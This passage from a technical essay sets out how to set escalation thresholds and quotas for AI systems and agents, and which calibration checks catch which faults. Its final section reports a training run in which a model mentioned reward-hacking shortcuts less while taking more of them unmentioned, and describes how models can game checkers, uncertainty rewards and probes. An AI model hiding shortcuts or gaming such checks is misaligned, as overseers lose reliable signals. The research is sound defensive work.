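Whatever the signal, the operator should set the threshold on the exact model that will run, after its last round of training, because each of the regularizers in the earlier sections can shift the scores. The operator runs this model on cases with known outcomes, fits a temperature or an increasing curve (or tries logit normalization if the classifier used label smoothing), and picks the threshold with the lowest cost. The operator should then test the threshold on a second batch of cases, because it will look slightly too good on the batch used to choose it.

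Setting a strict threshold requires many cases. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of the kept cases are wrong, the operator needs about 300 kept cases with no errors, because a system with a true error rate of 1% would get 300 cases right about 5% of the time.

With a quota, the operator decides what share of cases the reviewers can handle and escalates that share, lowest scores first, without choosing a confidence level. In the 1,000-case example, if every score rises by 0.12 and none reaches the cap at 1, a 40% quota still escalates the same 400 cases and the cost stays at 700.

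A quota does not protect against changes in how the scores rank cases. If training gives the coin-toss cases the highest scores and the 80% group the lowest, as in the earlier table, the quota escalates the whole 80% group and 100 of the safest cases. The system then acts on all the coin tosses, so expected errors rise from 30 to 75 and the cost rises to 1,150. The share of escalated cases stays at 40%, so a dashboard that tracks only that share would not reveal the problem.

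A quota also doesn't adjust when the work gets harder. Suppose the mix changes to 400 cases with a 95% chance of being right, 400 with 80% and 200 with 50%. A 40% quota now costs 1,000, while a threshold of 0.90 on accurate scores would escalate 600 cases and cost 800. A quota suits an operator limited mainly by reviewers' time, but it requires regular checks for errors among the cases that aren't escalated.

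For an agent that works in steps, a quota over steps is not a quota over tasks. If a threshold flags 5% of steps at random, a task of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one flag. Wang, Oh and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest score that each past task reached. They also divide the budget between a check before the task and checks during it. To escalate a share p_all of tasks overall after the first check takes p_first, the later checks should take

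(p_all − p_first) / (1 − p_first)

of the remaining tasks. With an overall budget of 40% and 20% at the start, that is 25% of the rest.

### Checks that reveal each kind of damage

No single measure detects every fault, as the table shows.

| Damage | Check that reveals it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too high or too low | Signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin | AUROC |
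| Cases in the wrong order | AUROC | ECE |
| Scores nearly all the same | AUROC and a plot of the scores | ECE |
| Errors among the most confident cases | Error rate at the share of cases the system will keep | AUROC over all cases |
| Failure on unfamiliar cases | The same measures on data from another source | Any test on familiar data |

Mammen and colleagues' results show why ECE is not enough. On Python tasks with the DeepSeek model, the average token probability had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.002 after fitting, but its AUROC of 0.520 was barely better than chance. The fitted curve must have given almost every attempt a score close to the overall success rate of 35.6%. The action probe's ECE was twenty times as large, at 0.040, but its AUROC was 0.784, so it would be far more useful for escalation.

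ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises toward a confidence that was already too high, as it did under GRPO. Ma and colleagues therefore report a separate calibration error for the overconfident bins, and by that measure GRPO made the token probabilities less well calibrated. A simpler precaution is to report average confidence and accuracy separately, before and after training.

Checks at the operating point matter because an average over all cases can obscure errors in the cases the system acts on. A system that acts on its most confident 20% of cases should be judged on the errors in that 20%, where label smoothing did most of its harm.

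Tests on shifted data matter just as much, because good calibration on familiar cases does not reliably predict calibration elsewhere. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tests. In Jenane and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the Brier reward went from 15.7% to 33.3% on math, while the one trained with the entropy target improved. Most of the difference between the two models would not have shown up in tests on familiar questions alone.

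Agents need these checks at every step where they might escalate. A score of 0.7 can be accurate at the start of a task and far too high at step eight, because the easy tasks have often finished by then, leaving the harder ones. Pooling all the steps can hide this, since scores that are too low early on can offset scores that are too high later. The time of the handover matters too. On tasks that often needed help, Wang, Oh and colleagues compared their system with one that handed over at shuffled times. Their system succeeded on 64.6% of tasks at $0.67 each, and the shuffled one on 60.4% at $0.79.

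### Whether a trained signal remains informative

Training a signal directly may make it look better without making it more truthful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analyzed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked at how often the model took shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, and whether the model mentioned them.

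Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed about the same. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

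An escalation gate triggered by admissions in the reasoning would have become less useful as training went on, even as the reasoning appeared to improve. Expressions of doubt could also become a less useful signal if a reward model scores them lower.

A proper scoring rule compares the confidence a model states with what happens. Under the Brier score, hiding doubt raises the expected loss, from 0.24 to 0.40 in the earlier example, so training favors accurate statements over reassuring ones. By contrast, a penalty on the reasoning alone can fall when a model stops mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it still takes one.

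A scoring rule still rewards a model for predicting the checker's verdict, which can be wrong. If a checker passes every right answer and also 10% of the wrong ones, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores best on average by reporting 64%. The problem is worse if the model has found a shortcut that always passes the tests. Its honest forecast of passing is then 100%, so the gate will let the work through.

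Scoring rules also reward predictability, since the expected Brier loss p(1 − p) is zero when either success or failure is certain. RLCR's reward for correctness is large enough to prevent deliberate failure on single questions. It is unclear whether it would be large enough for an agent that can abandon a long task early.

Fixed rewards for admitting uncertainty are easier to exploit. If "I'm not sure" always earns 0.5, a model that is right 40% of the time does best by saying it every time. *UCPO* studies reward hacking and overconfidence under rewards like this. It normalizes the rewards for definite and uncertain responses separately, and adjusts the weight on uncertainty as the model improves and for the difficulty of each question.

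In RLCR, the calibration reward also acts on the reasoning before the stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that doubts written down during reasoning help a model state accurate confidence, and this benefit could be lost if training made the reasoning less faithful. DCPO reduces this risk by applying the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens, though the reasoning uses the same weights and could still change indirectly.

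A developer can watch for this by keeping one signal, such as sampling agreement or an activation probe, out of training and regularly comparing it with the stated confidence on cases with known outcomes. If the stated confidence starts to rank those cases less accurately than the other signal does, the reward is probably distorting it. The probe works as a check only if nobody uses its output as a reward, because otherwise the model could learn to change its activations instead of its answers.
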